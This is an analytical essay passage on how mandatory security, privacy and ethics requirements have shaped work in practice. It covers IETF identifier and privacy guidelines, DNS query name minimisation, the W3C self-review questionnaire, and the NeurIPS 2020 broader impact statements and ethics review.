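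Early specifications built the interface identifier, the second half of an IPv6 address, from the device's permanent hardware address. This guaranteed uniqueness but also let a website recognise the same laptop at home and at work. The IETF acknowledged this kind of tracking in January 2001 and introduced temporary addresses for devices to use alongside the permanent ones. In 2006, three years after the full security guidelines, RFC 4291 still required the old format for almost all ordinary addresses. This is the strongest example of a known problem persisting despite the rule, although temporary addresses partly solved it.

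NTP, which keeps computers' clocks accurate, had a similar leak. Its 2010 specification had many machines send an identifier containing the address of their time server. A 2016 draft described the leak and proposed a fix, but the working group lost interest and the effort ended.

### A specific duty

Gont and Arce published two further documents in July 2023. One, *On the Generation of Transient Numeric Identifiers* (RFC 9415), sorts identifiers by what each needs in order to work and how much damage a failure would do, and then recommends methods for generating them. For example, a duplicate number might cost one lost packet, which the sender can transmit again, or it might break a connection altogether. The other, *Security Considerations for Transient Numeric Identifiers Employed in Network Protocols* (RFC 9416), amends the IETF's security guidelines. It makes four demands of any specification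 that uses such identifiers, in the IETF's usual capitals, where MUST is absolute and SHOULD allows exceptions for good reasons:

- The specification MUST state what the identifier needs for different programs to work together, such as uniqueness, and how severe a failure would be.
- The authors MUST assess the identifier's vulnerabilities as part of the specification process. The assessment should cover at least spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and gaining unauthorised privileges.
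- The specification SHOULD NOT use predictable identifiers, unless the protocol cannot work without the predictability.
- The specification SHOULD recommend a method of generating the identifier that reduces the vulnerabilities found in the assessment.

Authors must do all this even if the protocol uses encryption or authentication, so a sentence like the one in the 1995 IPv6 specification would no longer be enough.

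The first demand could change a design by itself. Authors who had to write down that the IPv6 number needs to be unique only between two addresses would see that a shared counter does more than necessary. They could then look for a method that produces unique numbers and reveals less. A general instruction to discuss security gives them no reason to ask what this particular field requires.

However, both MUSTs concern analysis, and the two demands that bear directly on the design are only SHOULDs, so authors can use a predictable identifier and still comply if they have a good enough reason. The rule also requires authors to carry out the assessment but does not explicitly require them to publish it in full, which could make compliance difficult for outsiders to check.

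The wording became stricter during review. A reviewer from the IETF's transport area marked Gont and Arce's December 2020 draft "Not ready". A later draft still made the analysis a SHOULD and contained no direct advice against predictable identifiers. The published version strengthened the requirement and added that advice. The final rule is itself an example of reviewers or other participants changing a document's substance before approval, though the drafts don't show who asked for each change.

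### Missed flaws and caught flaws

These cases are good evidence that authors can satisfy a general duty to discuss security and still miss a type of flaw well known to specialists, but they don't establish how often that happens. Gont and Arce were arguing for a new rule, and they describe their timeline as a sample. Gont had also written or co-written several of the repairs, so he knows the failures well but is not a neutral judge of the rule as a whole.

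A history of attacks includes only flaws that were not caught before publication. Gont and Arce's timeline would look the same even if authors had corrected ten predictable counters for every one they published. Estimating how often the rule works would require tracing how each specification that defines identifiers, including the sound ones, changed from its first draft.

It is also uncertain how much the specific rule would have prevented. Gont and Arce say that standards work on identifiers can improve both specifications and software. The DNS case supports them, since the 2009 standard led programmers to randomise the ports that DNS software uses, though a widely publicised attack six months earlier may explain much of that change. Better specifications also can't help where programmers disregard them. Gont and Arce report that in 2023 some popular operating systems still did not randomise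 TCP's starting numbers as the standard recommended.

No one appears to have published a count of how many specifications have met the four demands since July 2023. A useful first check would cover documents that define or extend an identifier, such as *IPv6 Extended Fragment Header* (Templin, 2023), a December 2023 draft that proposes a longer Identification number for fast networks. It would need a comparison group from before the amendment, because some designers had already moved to unpredictable identifiers by then. It would also have to record the method used in each final specification, since authors could add the required assessment and still keep the counter.

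## Privacy considerations without a requirement

In July 2013, ten years before the amendment on identifiers, the Internet Architecture Board published *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (RFC 6973). It gives protocol designers a long list of questions about privacy but doesn't require them to write a privacy section. The same engineers have therefore been required to address security but only advised to address privacy. At least one heavily used part of the Internet became more private without a requirement.

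### The proposal that nobody answered

In 2003, John Morris and Alan Davidson had made the more ambitious proposal that the IETF carry out a "public policy assessment" for every standard it adopted. Morris told Rabkin and colleagues that "not many people paid much mind." They report that nobody commented publicly on the draft, no later document cited it, and it expired.

By November 2010, Rabkin and colleagues thought that standards bodies were ready to take privacy seriously, but still advised against mandatory statements. One reason was that nobody has to use the IETF. A company that finds it slow or demanding can take a protocol to another standards body or publish it alone, as Sun did at first with Java. Standards bodies were already under this pressure. In 2001 the International Telecommunication Union introduced a fast-track approval process because its members, especially companies,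 wanted one.

They also reasoned that security had established methods and a place in the computer science curriculum, while methods for judging the privacy effects of a technical design were still immature. They added that engineers broadly agree on what a secure protocol is, but views of privacy differ widely between cultures and individuals.

As an alternative to a mandate, Rabkin and colleagues wanted standards bodies to give working groups questions that would help them spot problems, and to record good solutions for reuse. They also wanted experts in law and policy to work with a group throughout, to avoid last-minute "helicopter" visits by advocates.

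The argument about expertise is more convincing, and the early security sections support it. But Rabkin and colleagues give no example of anyone leaving the IETF because of its security rule, and one more heading would have been a weak reason to leave.

### What the privacy guidelines cover

Rabkin and colleagues had recommended starting from the 2003 questions, which Hannes Tschofenig had recently updated. Tschofenig and Morris were both on the seven-person team, led by Alissa Cooper, that wrote RFC 6973. Cooper and colleagues decline to define privacy, but they describe nine threats to it and three kinds of remedy. Data minimisation means collecting, sending and keeping only what a task needs. User participation means telling people what happens to their data and giving them some control over it. Security means keeping the data from people who have no right to it.

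| Threat | What happens | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Someone monitors a person's communications or activities | All three |
| Stored data compromise | An outsider gets into data that a system has kept | Data minimisation, security |
| Intrusion | Spam or an attack disturbs a person's life | Security |
| Misattribution | A person gets the blame for someone else's actions | Security |
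| Correlation | Someone combines separate pieces of information about a person | Data minimisation |
| Identification | Someone links information to a particular person | Data minimisation |
| Secondary use | Someone uses data for a new purpose without consent | All three |
| Disclosure | Someone reveals information that changes how others judge a person | All three |
| Exclusion | People can't find out what others hold about them or influence its use | User participation |

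Cooper and colleagues ask designers to question the security guidelines' assumption that the computers at either end are safe. The operator of a server authorized to receive or relay a message can still record its contents, combine them with other data and pass them on. Cooper and colleagues therefore do not list encryption as a remedy for correlation. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers out, but the recipient can still read everything, so the only protection against the recipient is to send less.

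The guidelines end with 17 groups of questions. Designers should ask which identifiers the protocol could leave out or make less revealing and still work, how long identifiers last, and whether users can replace them. If the default settings are not the most protective ones, designers should explain why. Cooper and colleagues don't recommend particular answers, because the IETF's protocols are too varied. They also don't expect designers to imagine every possible use. Someone who writes an extension to HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, needn't analyse what would happen if a hospital used it for patient records.

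Cooper and colleagues also describe an early analysis that affected a design. While the IETF was setting up a working group on sharing people's locations, a privacy threat analysis showed that the system would need a way for people to consent. Participants noticed that "presence" systems, which show a user's contacts whether the user is online, already let users approve who can see them, so they decided to build location sharing on the same framework. That is a level 4 effect, and it happened without a compulsory privacy section. However, Cooper and colleagues call the presence framework "nearly a worst-case scenario" for privacy, because its intermediary servers have access to what users share and could keep it indefinitely.

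### Whether to make the section compulsory

Under RFC 6973, authors decide for each document whether to discuss privacy in its own section, within the security section or throughout the text. Some documents, such as an audio format specification, may not need a privacy discussion.

The decision not to require a privacy section was contested. In July 2016 Cooper spoke about the guidelines to a human rights group at the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's sister organisation for longer-term research (IRTF agenda, 2016). The slides, *Lessons from RFC 6973*, list that decision among several that were "hard-fought".

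Frank Dawson of Nokia argued the opposite on a W3C mailing list within weeks of publication. He wanted every specification to have a "MUST section" on privacy, either alone or merged with security. Authors whose work had a negligible effect on privacy could say so there, but he argued that if the section was optional, others could leave it out when privacy mattered. Natale (2013), of the research organisation MITRE, replied in support and preferred the merged version.

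Dawson was right that silence is ambiguous. By Doty's count most RFCs didn't mention privacy, and a reader can't tell whether their authors had looked for problems. A sentence claiming there are none would at least give a reviewer something to challenge. The history of security sections suggests that many authors would have written such a sentence without looking, which is a reason to expect little benefit from the rule. It would do harm if reviewers treated the sentence as proof that someone had checked.

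### Mass surveillance as a technical attack

Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency began in June 2013, a month before the privacy guidelines appeared. That November, the IETF discussed surveillance at a plenary session in Vancouver, and participants strongly agreed that protocols should resist it. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258; Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) recorded this consensus the following May. The privacy guidelines had taken three years from first draft to publication, and the security guidelines had taken longer.

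RFC 7258 names neither Snowden nor any agency, but the Internet Society article *IETF Issues RFC 7258 Declaring That Pervasive Monitoring Is An Attack* (Robachevsky, 2014) tied it to the surveillance that people had "learned about over the last year". The Register made the same link in its headline, *IETF plans to NSA-proof all future internet protocols* (2014), and pointed out that practically every layer of the Internet's protocols dates from "a more innocent era".

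Farrell and Tschofenig use "attack" in a technical sense, for behaviour that subverts the intentions of people who are communicating, without their agreement. The attacker's motive is irrelevant. A government agency, an advertising company and a criminal gang can all use the same techniques, so a protocol can't block one and allow another. Pervasive monitoring differs from other attacks in being indiscriminate and very large in scale. Farrell and Tschofenig don't expect protocols to prevent it entirely, but better designs can make it more expensive, force it into the open or make it easier to detect.

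Designers must be able to explain how they considered such monitoring and, if it is relevant to their protocol, justify the related design decisions. Farrell and Tschofenig state that this doesn't call for a new section, but designers must have a good answer "if asked". They should also get reviews early, because changing the basic structure of a protocol late takes a lot of work. There are limits to how far a design should prevent monitoring, since network operators need to monitor traffic to keep networks running and spam filters have to read mail. A design that made networks unmanageable would be unacceptable.

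This duty concerns the design itself, which the privacy guidelines had only asked people to think about. But it works only if somebody asks. An Area Director who asks can hold up the draft until the answer is satisfactory. If nobody asks, the published document may not show whether its authors considered surveillance, so compliance is harder to count than with a compulsory section.

### How a DNS lookup changed

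The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as www.example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Bortzmeyer (2015), in *DNS privacy considerations*, analysed what DNS reveals. A user's device sends its query to a resolver, often one run by the user's Internet provider. If the resolver has no stored answers, it first queries one of the root servers, which refers it to the servers for .com. Those refer it to the servers for example.com, which hold the address.

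Resolvers traditionally sent the full question to every server along the way. The root server's operator therefore learned that someone wanted www.example.com, although the server only needed the .com ending. The name can reveal private information. Bortzmeyer argues that the Alcoholics Anonymous website is public, but a particular person's visit to it should not be. The type of question can be revealing too, since a request for a domain's mail server suggests that the user is about to email someone there.

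The DNS specifications of 1987 did not require resolvers to send the full domain name to every server. In *DNS Query Name Minimisation to Improve Privacy*, an experimental RFC, Bortzmeyer (2016) called the practice "a tradition, not a protocol requirement". Paul Mockapetris, who designed the DNS, had told him that it was meant to reduce the number of queries. In the early days the same servers often handled both the root and .com, so sending the full name could save a query.

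A resolver that uses query name minimisation reveals one more part of the name at each step. The table shows a lookup with no stored answers.

| Server | Name it used to receive | Name it receives with minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Root | www.example.com | com |
| .com | www.example.com | example.com |
| example.com | www.example.com | www.example.com |

The resolver also hides the type of question from every server but the last. In the 2016 version, it asked for the names of the next servers instead, but some badly built servers refused such requests. The revised version, *DNS Query Name Minimisation to Improve Privacy* (Bortzmeyer, Dolmans and Hoffman, 2021), recommends sending an ordinary request for an address, which any server should handle and which blends in with other traffic.

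Minimisation can require extra queries because a name doesn't show where one server's responsibility ends and another's begins. Suppose example.com's servers also handle www.host.group.department.example.com. A traditional resolver that already has those servers' addresses gets its answer with one query, while a minimising resolver may have to send four, each for a longer name. Bortzmeyer and colleagues cite research that found up to 26% more lookups and up to 5% more failed ones, although caching reduces this overhead. Minimisation can also save queries. Once the root has returned that .example doesn't exist, the resolver doesn't need to look up any name that ends in .example.

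An attacker could exploit the extra queries by requesting names with more than a hundred parts, each of which would trigger another query. The 2016 version treated extra queries as a performance issue, and its mandatory security section didn't mention this attack. The 2021 version requires resolvers to limit the number of queries and recommends at most ten rounds. Resolvers can handle longer names within that limit by adding several parts in some rounds.

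By 2021 a large share of Internet resolvers supported minimisation in some form, and the IETF made it a Proposed Standard that November. This is a level 4 change in how the software works, though the DNS protocol stayed the same. The resolver still sees every question in full.

### What prompted the change

The fix was already in draft before the written analysis of the leak became an RFC. Bortzmeyer wrote both, and his June 2015 draft of the analysis refers readers to the minimisation draft as a possible solution. The analysis came out as an RFC in August 2015, seven months before the experimental version of the fix, but that order doesn't show that the analysis led to the fix.

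Bortzmeyer credits the idea to Olaf Kolkman but adds that it is probably much older. He cites a mailing list message from February 2010, more than three years before the privacy guidelines and the Snowden disclosures.

Bortzmeyer's account suggests that the disclosures prompted the work. In March 2016 he forwarded the announcement of the experimental RFC to perpass, the IETF's mailing list on pervasive monitoring. In that message, *RFC 7816 on DNS Query Name Minimisation to Improve Privacy*, he described it as "Another RFC which started from perpass" and joked that it had taken "only two years". Work therefore began around early 2014, within months of the plenary in Vancouver. He doesn't date Kolkman's flight, but it was plausibly for that meeting. His analysis of the DNS also cites MORECOWBELL, a surveillance programme in the leaked documents that used the DNS to gather information about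 people.

The guidelines also contributed. Both versions of the technique's specification cite them for the principle that sending less data causes fewer privacy problems, and Bortzmeyer modelled his analysis on their worked example. They also helped him explain that DNS servers matter because their operators can collect the data they receive, even though the servers are not attackers. People forget these servers in risk analyses because they sit outside the main conversation. However, an engineer can cite a principle to support an idea that came from elsewhere, and the 2010 message suggests that the idea for this technique did.

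Having a dedicated privacy working group seems to have mattered less. The IETF's DNS privacy group produced the analysis, but its DNS operations group handled the minimisation technique. Some group had to adopt the draft and see it through review, but it didn't need to be a privacy group.

The most likely explanation is that the disclosures gave engineers a reason to act on an existing idea and the guidelines helped them justify it. Ease of deployment must also have helped, since whoever runs a resolver can switch on minimisation without anyone else's cooperation, whereas encrypting DNS traffic requires changes at both ends.

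A compulsory privacy section probably would not have caused this. Like the security rule, it would have applied only to new documents, and the tradition was older than either. Still, this is a single case that stands out because it succeeded. It can't show how many newer protocols have data leaks that someone would have noticed if they had been required to answer a question about privacy.

### How widely engineers used the guidelines

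Cooper's slides report mixed results after three years. Protocol designers were more aware of privacy, as many of the documents that reached the steering group showed, and more privacy-friendly features were in use. But authors used the checklist "only occasionally", and attention to privacy still depended heavily on who the authors, reviewers and Area Directors "happen to be". The IETF had also set up a privacy directorate, a counterpart to the Security Directorate, but couldn't sustain it.

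The lack of a directorate may have mattered more than the lack of a required section, because it left Area Directors without a regular supply of privacy reviewers.

Citations also suggest modest use of the guidelines. The IETF's *References to RFC 6973*, an automatically compiled list, included 71 RFCs by spring 2026. About 2,900 RFC numbers had been added since RFC 6973, so roughly one later RFC in forty cited it. Authors can work through its questions without citing it, so the count doesn't measure how many considered privacy. Thirteen of the 71 cite the guidelines as essential reading, and six of those are about the DNS.

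Two more of the thirteen analyse the privacy of DHCP, the protocol that gives a device its address when it joins a network. One covers the original protocol and the other the version for IPv6. Like the DNS analysis, they are separate informational documents about existing protocols, so they can cover old designs that a rule for new specifications would miss. Changing those designs would require a further document.

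### The web consortium's questionnaire

The W3C now comes closer to requiring privacy sections than the IETF does. W3C's *Self-Review Questionnaire* (2025) has 22 questions for designers of web browser features, and states that specifications "should have" both security and privacy sections. It tells authors to write these sections before requesting a privacy or security review, and to send their answers when they request one from the group that oversees the web's architecture. The questionnaire is a working document without the W3C's formal endorsement, but its link to reviews gives authors a practical reason to complete it.

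W3C also anticipates boilerplate answers. Authors may write that a feature has no known security impact, but they should justify the claim, because most features make it at least slightly easier for websites to tell one browser from another. They also shouldn't just paste their answers into the specification. One of the remedies W3C lists is dropping the feature, which authors would rarely find attractive if they wrote the section at the end of the process. W3C therefore advises them to start on the questions early, while the design is still easy to change.

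Several of the questionnaire's examples are real design changes. An early proposal for loading data files into web pages would have let an attacker substitute a program for the data without the user knowing, so the designers added a check to prevent this. The interface for game controllers hides a controller from websites until the player uses it. The examples illustrate good design, but there is no evidence that the questionnaire caused these changes.

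The specification for sharing a user's location with websites shows the limits of written advice. It includes privacy requirements for the sites, but when Doty, Mulligan and Wilde studied websites that used the feature, they found that none told users about their privacy practices before the browser asked for permission. A working group can change what a browser reveals, but it has little power over what websites do with the information.

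### The human rights guidelines

The human rights group that Cooper addressed in 2016 later wrote guidelines modelled on RFC 6973. *Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (ten Oever and Cath, 2017) contains the first version, published as RFC 8280. *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (Grover and ten Oever, 2024) updates it as RFC 9620. The guidelines include questions for designers, such as whether a protocol works over slow connections and whether it exposes information that would let a network operator favour some kinds of content over others. Both documents come from the research organisation, so neither is an IETF standard.

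Cooper had advised the group to focus on one neglected area at a time, such as resistance to censorship, and to show how an existing protocol would have differed if its designers had considered that area. The 2024 version covers twenty topics, including some on which the IETF already had guidance, such as security, privacy and support for different languages.

Volunteers use the guidelines to review drafts and can send the results to the authors. IRTF's *Human Rights Reviews* describes these reviews as individual contributions that the volunteers hope authors and the steering group will consider, so a review can't block a draft. Grover and ten Oever acknowledge that reviews at Last Call are less likely to lead to significant changes than earlier ones. They also write that privacy reviews, "let alone human rights impact assessments", are "neither standardized nor implemented".

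Uptake has been very low as measured by citations. IETF's *References to RFC 8280* listed only two published RFCs in April 2024, more than six years after the first version. One set requirements for identifying drones remotely, and the other collected reflections on the Snowden disclosures. The group is still active, and its July 2026 agenda, IRTF's *Human Rights Protocol Considerations (hrpc) RG* (2026), included a discussion of "new pathways" for bringing human rights into technical standards.

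## The NeurIPS 2020 broader impact statement

In 2020, NeurIPS became one of the first large AI conferences to require everyone who submitted a paper to discuss its social consequences. It received more than 9,000 submissions that year. The requirement went much further than the human rights review of Internet drafts, where volunteer reviewers can't make an author respond.

### What the rule required

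NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to include a statement of "the potential broader impact of their work", covering "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". They had to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The statement went after the eight content pages and didn't count towards the page limit.

The organisers announced the rule in February 2020, and full papers were due on 5 June. Researchers whose projects took a year or more had therefore done most of the work before they heard about the rule.

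At first it wasn't clear whether reviewers would see the statements. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, said that they would appear only in the final versions of papers, to keep the review anonymous, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020). But NeurIPS (2020), in its published answers to authors' questions, told them to include the section in the version for review. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) report, citing the programme chairs, that about 9% of submissions still lacked one.

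Authors could write that the discussion was "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. NeurIPS suggested a sentence for theoretical papers: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". For other papers, it supplied a template with blanks for a positive impact, a negative consequence and what might happen if the system failed. It also linked to fuller advice, including the proposal by Hecht and colleagues, but an author in a hurry could comply by using the organisers' boilerplate.

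Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), reviewers answered "yes", "no" or "only partially" when asked whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work. The organisers had promised not to reject a paper solely on the basis of this section, so a reviewer who answered "no", unlike an IETF Area Director, could not block a paper on that ground alone.

### How rarely papers mentioned harm before

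Internet engineers were already adding security sections when the IETF made them compulsory, but machine learning researchers were not in the habit of writing about risks. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and rated how far each paper considered possible negative effects. One paper discussed them, one more mentioned that they might exist, and the other 98 did neither.

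Two people independently rated 40% of the papers and agreed closely on this question. The sample is less suitable as a baseline for all of NeurIPS, because Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose influential papers, half of which were over a decade old by 2020. Less famous papers, for example on medical applications, may have mentioned harm more often. Still, two in a hundred is so low that the rate could still have risen a lot even if the sample was badly biased.

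In 2020, about nine in ten accepted papers included at least an attempt at a broader impact statement. That was a large increase in a single year, and it's hard to see what other than the rule could have caused it. At level 1, the NeurIPS requirement therefore had a much clearer effect than the IETF's.

### What authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* covers all 1,898 accepted papers. The mean statement length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138. Both were shorter than the 191-word example the organisers had linked to. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable".

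These are the final versions, which authors could revise until 22 October, after seeing their reviews. The statements in the original submissions may have been weaker, and those in rejected papers are mostly unavailable.

The researchers counted 185 papers, or 10%, as opting out. That total includes 45 of the 74 short statements they had found ambiguous; they counted the other 29 as attempts. One author expected no effects beyond those already "well understood by now", and another wrote only that a method "brings risk". The rate would have been 7% if the researchers had counted none of the 74 as opt-outs and 11% if they had counted all of them, so the ambiguity makes little difference to the overall result. Their decision to treat every statement over 60 words as a real attempt could matter more, since an author can take 80 words to explain why the question doesn't apply.

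The subject of the paper made a much larger difference.

| Main subject | Opted out | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |
| All papers | 10% | 169 words |

Three-quarters of theory papers had a statement even though their authors could have declined in one line. Some authors presumably had something to say, while others may have worried that a reviewer would mark "not applicable" as inadequate. Readers can't tell which motive applied from the text alone.

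Among applications, the statements in health papers averaged 265 words and those in computer vision papers averaged 166. Computer vision includes face recognition and other techniques useful for surveillance, so we might expect its statements to be longer than most. But they were slightly shorter than the average for the whole conference, which included hundreds of papers on theory and optimisation. Length is a poor measure of thought, though, because a short statement can name a serious harm.

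The researchers counted synonyms to compare the attention given to benefits and harms. The average statement had 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative". The gap was proportionally wider for "strength" and "limitation", at 1.3 and 0.6. They rightly call this a crude proxy, because an author who writes that a method could help doctors find tumours has described a benefit without using any word on the list. Still, the result agrees with what other researchers found by reading the statements.

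### Which harms they named

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements and grouped the contents into themes. The most common concerns were bias (24% of statements), robustness and reliability (21%), and privacy (19%). The environment and interpretability (whether people can understand how a system reaches its results) each came up in 10% of statements, and effects on work came up in 6%.

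They also looked at how authors described consequences, including how specific and certain the descriptions were. Some authors left out negative effects, some asserted that there were none, and some mentioned them briefly after a longer account of the benefits. Others wrote only about effects on their own technical field, for example that other researchers could build on the method. Such a statement satisfies the requirement for a section but doesn't address effects on society.

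Mentioning bias or privacy isn't enough for a statement to reach level 2. Nearly any paper on a system that learns from data could warn that biased data will produce biased results. The warning becomes specific when the author identifies which data, which people and which use of the method are the problem. A count of themes includes both general and specific warnings, so the share of statements that reached level 2 is probably well below the share that mentioned a recognised harm.

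Authors often interpreted the question differently. *AI Ethics Statements* gives examples of authors who considered only new risks introduced by their own paper, others who considered only effects within about six months, and one who wrote about reproducibility. The paper suggests that some authors may have confused the requirement with the "broader impacts" sections of grant applications, where applicants are supposed to promote the benefits of their work. American researchers would have known the phrase from the National Science Foundation, which uses it as one of its two funding criteria. The name may therefore have contributed to the positive tilt.

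Nanayakkara and colleagues also recorded what authors proposed to do about the harms and whom they held responsible. These proposals show some engagement with the problem but are far from level 4. Recommending that companies audit a system before using it, for example, doesn't change the system. None of the studies of the 2020 statements compared papers with earlier versions of the same projects, so they couldn't have detected a design change.

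### How much work went into them

The survey by Abuhamad and Rheault is the best source on how authors approached the task. Of their 50 respondents, 37 had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. Thirty-one of those wrote the statement with their co-authors, without outside help. The vast majority spent less than two hours on it, and just under half spent less than one. Nearly half said it wasn't challenging.

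Some respondents were dismissive. One admitted, "I wasn't particularly rigorous about it." Another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." The second complaint has some substance, because theorists in particular felt too far from any application to do more than speculate. Others said they weren't qualified to judge how their work affects society. When asked what would have helped, 92% of respondents chose examples of statements.

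More than three-quarters of those who submitted believed the statements had no influence on decisions, and nearly 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. Even so, 16 of the 37 were confident theirs met the requirement.

The respondents were a small group of volunteers, and researchers with accepted papers were probably overrepresented. Most respondents who spent under an hour on the statement had their papers accepted, whereas NeurIPS accepted about one submission in five. The survey suggests that quick statements were common, but given this likely skew, it is not evidence that they were good enough.

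Abuhamad and Rheault don't report when authors wrote their statements or whether writing them changed the research, the two facts that would matter most here. In two hours, an author could decide to withhold some code or notice that a dataset needs a warning, but couldn't redesign a method. Any larger change would have had to happen afterwards, in time authors didn't count as part of writing the statement, or in their next project.

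### The ethics review that ran beside it

NeurIPS also began an ethics review in 2020. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020), which describes a workshop at that year's conference, lists the review and the statement as separate mechanisms. Authors wrote the statement, while reviewers decided whether a paper needed an ethics review.

On the review form, NeurIPS asked reviewers whether the paper raised ethical concerns, such as data that reinforced unfair bias or a method whose main purpose was to injure people. Reviewers had to keep their overall score independent of their answer. If the area chair shared the concern, specialists in ethics and machine learning could examine the paper. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 ethics review, which Iason Gabriel chaired,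 as a pilot.

The organisers published the results of the ethics review before the conference, and *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, reprints them. The 22 ethics reviewers assessed only the 13 papers that had both an ethics flag and strong technical reviews. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on conditions. The organisers don't give the outcome for the other two, which were presumably accepted without conditions.

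For some of the seven papers, authors had to thoroughly revise the broader impact section and discuss risks and ways to reduce them more clearly, which is reframing (level 3). For others, they had to change the work itself, for instance by removing problematic datasets (level 4). The organisers don't say how many papers fell into each group. An area chair had to check the final version of each paper before its acceptance became definite.

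#### Whether ethics alone could sink a paper

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. The organisers' account of the 2020 conference contradicts this. They wrote that they had rejected the four papers "because of ethical considerations", although the technical reviewers had liked them. The call for papers had also warned that the conference might reject a submission on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". VentureBeat's *NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reports four ethical rejections.

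The mistake probably comes from NeurIPS's promise not to reject a paper just because its broader impact statement was poor. NeurIPS could still reject a paper for unethical research, such as a harmful dataset, even if the statement was careful.

This arrangement may have discouraged authors from writing candidly about risks. Describing a serious misuse in detail gave reviewers a reason to flag the paper, whereas a vague statement carried almost no risk. There is no evidence on how often authors thought this way, or on whether any of the 13 flags was prompted by a statement. But such an incentive would be consistent with the positive tilt of the statements.

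#### What the review changed

The ethics review produced the only documented changes to research at NeurIPS that year. Unlike the statement, it had expert readers and the power to refuse publication, much as the IETF's steering group does.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the statement. The ethics reviewers saw only papers already flagged as troubling, so they had more to correct. They also reviewed finished submissions, and changes made after submission leave a record that earlier changes don't.

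The ethics review also covered only about one submission in 700. A flagged paper with weak technical reviews never reached the ethics reviewers, so its authors could take the same dataset to another conference without hearing from one. The organisers defended the pilot as an important addition and praised the quality of the assessments. The blog Computational Complexity was more cautious, because outsiders couldn't tell what criteria had led to the four rejections. There could be good reasons, such as a breach of professional ethics, but the post warns of "a fine line" between rejecting a paper for those reasons and rejecting it because its questions or results are unwelcome.

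A conference can have an ethics process and still leave the research unchanged, as an earlier case shows. Prunkl and colleagues describe a 2015 study of Internet censorship that used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent, to test which websites they could reach. After a long argument, the programme committee of SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks, published the paper with a note at the top about the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues conclude from this that ethical oversight is less effective where researchers haven't yet agreed on the norms. NeurIPS was willing to go further in 2020, at least for a handful of papers.

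### The 4,337-word statement

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper in which OpenAI presented its language model GPT-3, has a statement of 4,337 words, more than 25 times the average length. The statement discusses potential misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Including it raises the average statement length for papers on language processing from 223 words to 340.

The paper credits the people who analysed threats and fairness, and for some of its authors this was their main contribution. The analysis was a research effort of its own, and the paper won one of the conference's best paper awards. This is good evidence that authors could use the unlimited space for serious analysis without hurting their chances.

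In 2020, OpenAI also restricted access to GPT-3. It kept the model on its own computers and let approved developers send text to it, instead of publishing it for anyone to download. One of its stated reasons was that this made misuse easier to stop. These facts alone don't establish that the restriction was a level 5 effect of the NeurIPS rule.

There is no direct evidence that the NeurIPS requirement led OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-3, and the timing counts against it. OpenAI had already held back the full version of the previous model, GPT-2, in February 2019, citing the danger of misuse, a year before NeurIPS announced the requirement. It also had a commercial reason to restrict GPT-3, because it was selling access. More likely, OpenAI produced both the long statement and the restricted release because it already employed people to study misuse. The requirement may have affected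 how much of their analysis appeared in the paper. Showing that it affected the release would take internal records of what OpenAI planned before anyone drafted the section.

### Predicted benefits and risks

Prunkl and colleagues set out four benefits the requirement might bring and six ways it might go wrong. Their paper is dated February 2021, after the first round was over, so not all of these predictions were blind. For example, they knew that some reviewers had complained on social media about the quality of the statements. But they were writing about such requirements in general, so the 2020 results are a reasonable first test.

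| Prediction | Evidence from 2020 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Benefits* | | |
| Anticipation: researchers notice risks early | The most common themes were already well known | Little support |
| Action: someone responds to the risks | No study traced a response to a statement | Unknown |
| Reflection and awareness | 90% attempted a statement, but most surveyed authors spent under two hours | Some, usually brief |
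| Coordination: shared concerns and work across disciplines | Common themes are visible, and 16% of surveyed submitters sought outside help | Weak support |
| *Risks* | | |
| Poor quality | Short texts that favour benefits | Confirmed |
| Trivialising ethics | Many perfunctory statements | Plausible |
| Negative attitudes | Hostile comments in the survey | Present, cause uncertain |
| False sense of security | Nobody tested readers | Unknown |
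| Unintended signals | Most surveyed submitters thought the statement didn't count | Some support |
| Polarisation | Opinions were split, but not between academia and industry | Not shown |

The result on anticipation is the most disappointing for supporters. They had argued that researchers' inside knowledge would help them foresee risks, but the statements mostly covered bias, robustness and privacy, which had been in the news for years. That was acceptable by the standard of Hecht and colleagues, who had asked for no more as a first step. A tally of themes would also miss an original warning that appeared in only one paper, and such a warning might be more useful than a hundred remarks about bias. To find out whether there were any, someone with expert knowledge of each method would have to read the statements.

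*AI Ethics Statements* is more positive about whether authors reflected, and treats the 90% who wrote something as having taken the opportunity to do so. That seems too quick, since an author can fill 60 words without reflecting on anything, particularly with an outline to copy. The survey respondents who said they valued the thought process are better evidence, though there were few of them.

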